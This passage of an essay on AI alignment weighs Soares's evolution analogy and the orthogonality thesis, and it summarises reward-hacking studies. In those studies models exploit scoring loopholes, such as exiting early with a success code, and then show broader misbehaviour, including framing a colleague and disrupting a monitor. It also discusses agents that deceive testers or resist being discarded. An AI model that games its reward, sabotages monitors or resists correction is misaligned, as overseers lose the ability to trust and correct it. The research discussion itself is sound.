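Designers can change the training environment, which the argument treats as fixed. If they move the cheese out of the corner in one maze out of ten, the corner-seeker's average falls to 0.82 while the cheese-seeker's stays at 0.9, so selection now favors the cheese-seeker. This works for any pair of goals that the designer thinks to separate, but the designer may not think of every pair, so the coverage problem arises for goals as well as for tasks.

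Soares accepts that people who foresee the difficulty have a better chance than natural selection had. A commenter on his post adds that any solution will exploit some difference between evolution and AI training, so we can't tell from the human example which proposals will fail. The commenter also asks why an AI should learn to pursue goals single-mindedly before, or even around the time, it becomes superhuman at science. The two skills might share a structure but develop at very different times, just as matter and energy are equivalent but the industrial revolution gave people vast amounts of energy without letting them create matter in bulk.

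The best reply is that training on human text does correct how a language model represents what people value. A model trained on a story in which Ben lies to Anna about the biscuits has to predict that she will mind. If it represents people's values wrongly, its loss goes up.

Soares answers that knowing what people value is an ability, which doesn't determine how the agent will use it. A con artist also knows what people value. Soares therefore doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way about how it will use that knowledge.

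He seems right about that, but the reply still weakens his analogy with evolution. As he says, apes couldn't reason about genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them eat for the sake of fitness. A language model has a concept of honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest. Reinforcement learning then only has to connect the model's behaviour to that concept, which is presumably much easier than creating the concept and the motive together. Unfortunately, the model also has a concept of appearing honest, and appearing honest may earn the same reward as being honest.

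### What a model learns from cheating

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models learned to exploit the scoring of programming tasks, a practice known as *reward hacking*, and then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the broader misbehaviour disappeared when the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, even though the models still learned to use them. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*.

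Anthropic used its own models and training environments, so outsiders couldn't tell how general the result was. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They used programming-contest problems and left three loopholes in the marking. One loophole let a program pass by quitting early with the code that signals success.

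The researchers told the models about the loopholes in two ways. In some runs, they described the exploits in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the exploits, such as news articles and blog posts, and then gave no hints during reinforcement learning. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

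Afterwards they gave the models six tests of misbehaviour. One tested whether a model would frame a colleague, and another whether it would disrupt a system that monitored it. A separate AI model graded the answers and had instructions to count only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. These are the results for the runs that used documents and learned to cheat:

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
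|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Nobody had rewarded the models for framing anyone. But the effect was uneven across tests, and the one about framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the top row. The smaller Olmo model also began to misbehave slightly more when the loopholes were closed, so its increase is less certain than the larger model's. The other two models, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, didn't learn to cheat from the documents. In further runs that combined documents and instructions, the largest model learned to cheat and then misbehaved less than before.

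Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting on the smaller Olmo model, with one run for each wording. Misbehaviour on the two tests in the table was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. A later paper, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which pools four or five runs per setting, found that reward hacking increased misbehaviour and that inoculation prompting reduced it, as did training in more robust environments. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), however, inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. *Inoculation Adapters* cites evidence that the misbehaviour can remain hidden and reappear when a prompt resembles the one used in training.

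If Anthropic's result holds up, it strongly supports one step of the asymmetry argument. Two models can earn the same reward by cheating in the same way, yet only one becomes broadly malicious, so the reward can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the model has learned from human text that people who cheat against instructions, unlike those who use a permitted trick, tend to be bad in other ways. If so, human concepts shape what the model becomes.

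*Shallow Beliefs* adds a reason to doubt that designers can easily control this. The researchers used artificial documents to give a model a belief that should have worked like inoculation. In tests, the model behaved as though it held the belief, but reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that had misbehaved in an evaluation. In August 2026 it concluded that the agents seemed mainly driven to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

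### Whether specifying good goals is circular too

The three premises can also be stated about good goals: designers must make the score reward good goals, doing so requires understanding what good goals are, and designers lack that understanding.

Premise 1 is harder to deny for goals than for abilities. The pebble collector may benefit from understanding tides, but it gains nothing by caring about the swimmers. Selecting for many different scores can produce the same abilities without rewarding them directly, because those abilities are useful for many different ends. Concern for others has to be useful in the particular environment, as it presumably was for our ancestors, or somebody has to reward it.

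Ecoffet and colleagues mention that selecting only for ability might still produce moral agents if *moral realism* is true. Some moral claims would then be objective facts, and sufficiently rational agents might converge on them as they converge on arithmetic. But an agent might discover that cruelty is wrong and not care. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of ability can be combined with almost any goal. If this is right, moral knowledge does not guarantee moral behaviour.

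Under Premise 2, the important difference is that people can recognise ability more reliably than good intentions, because a candidate can fake good intentions but not the factors of 8,051. *AGI Ruin* makes this point about all training on outward behaviour, since an agent with other goals may behave well to deceive the people testing it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest developing automatic ways to examine an agent's internal workings, but warn that an open-ended search might produce designs that take people enormous effort to understand.

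Trying again is also riskier. A designer who picks environments at random can discard 299 failures and keep the one success, but a highly capable agent with bad goals may prevent anyone from discarding it. This is why Yudkowsky thinks the first attempt has to work. Researchers caught the cheating models above in tests, so some failures appear while they are still harmless. Soares expects such tests to give false reassurance later, because an agent can pass them all before it is capable enough for its goals to matter most.

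Premise 3 looks weaker for goals. People disagree about ethics, but hardly anyone needs a theory to know that framing a colleague is wrong. Soares thinks it is harder to aim an AI at anything than to decide where to aim it. He thinks a designer could specify a process for working out what people value instead of writing down what goodness is. This resembles borrowing intelligence from human text, since in both cases the designer relies on something people already have instead of defining it. But he considers this goal far too difficult for the first AGI and would give that system a simple, limited task.

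To illustrate the remaining difficulty, Soares gives the example of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. The task requires great ability but no moral philosophy, and its goal can be stated in one sentence. Soares still considers getting a capable AI to adopt that goal, and to stop afterwards, one of the central unsolved problems.
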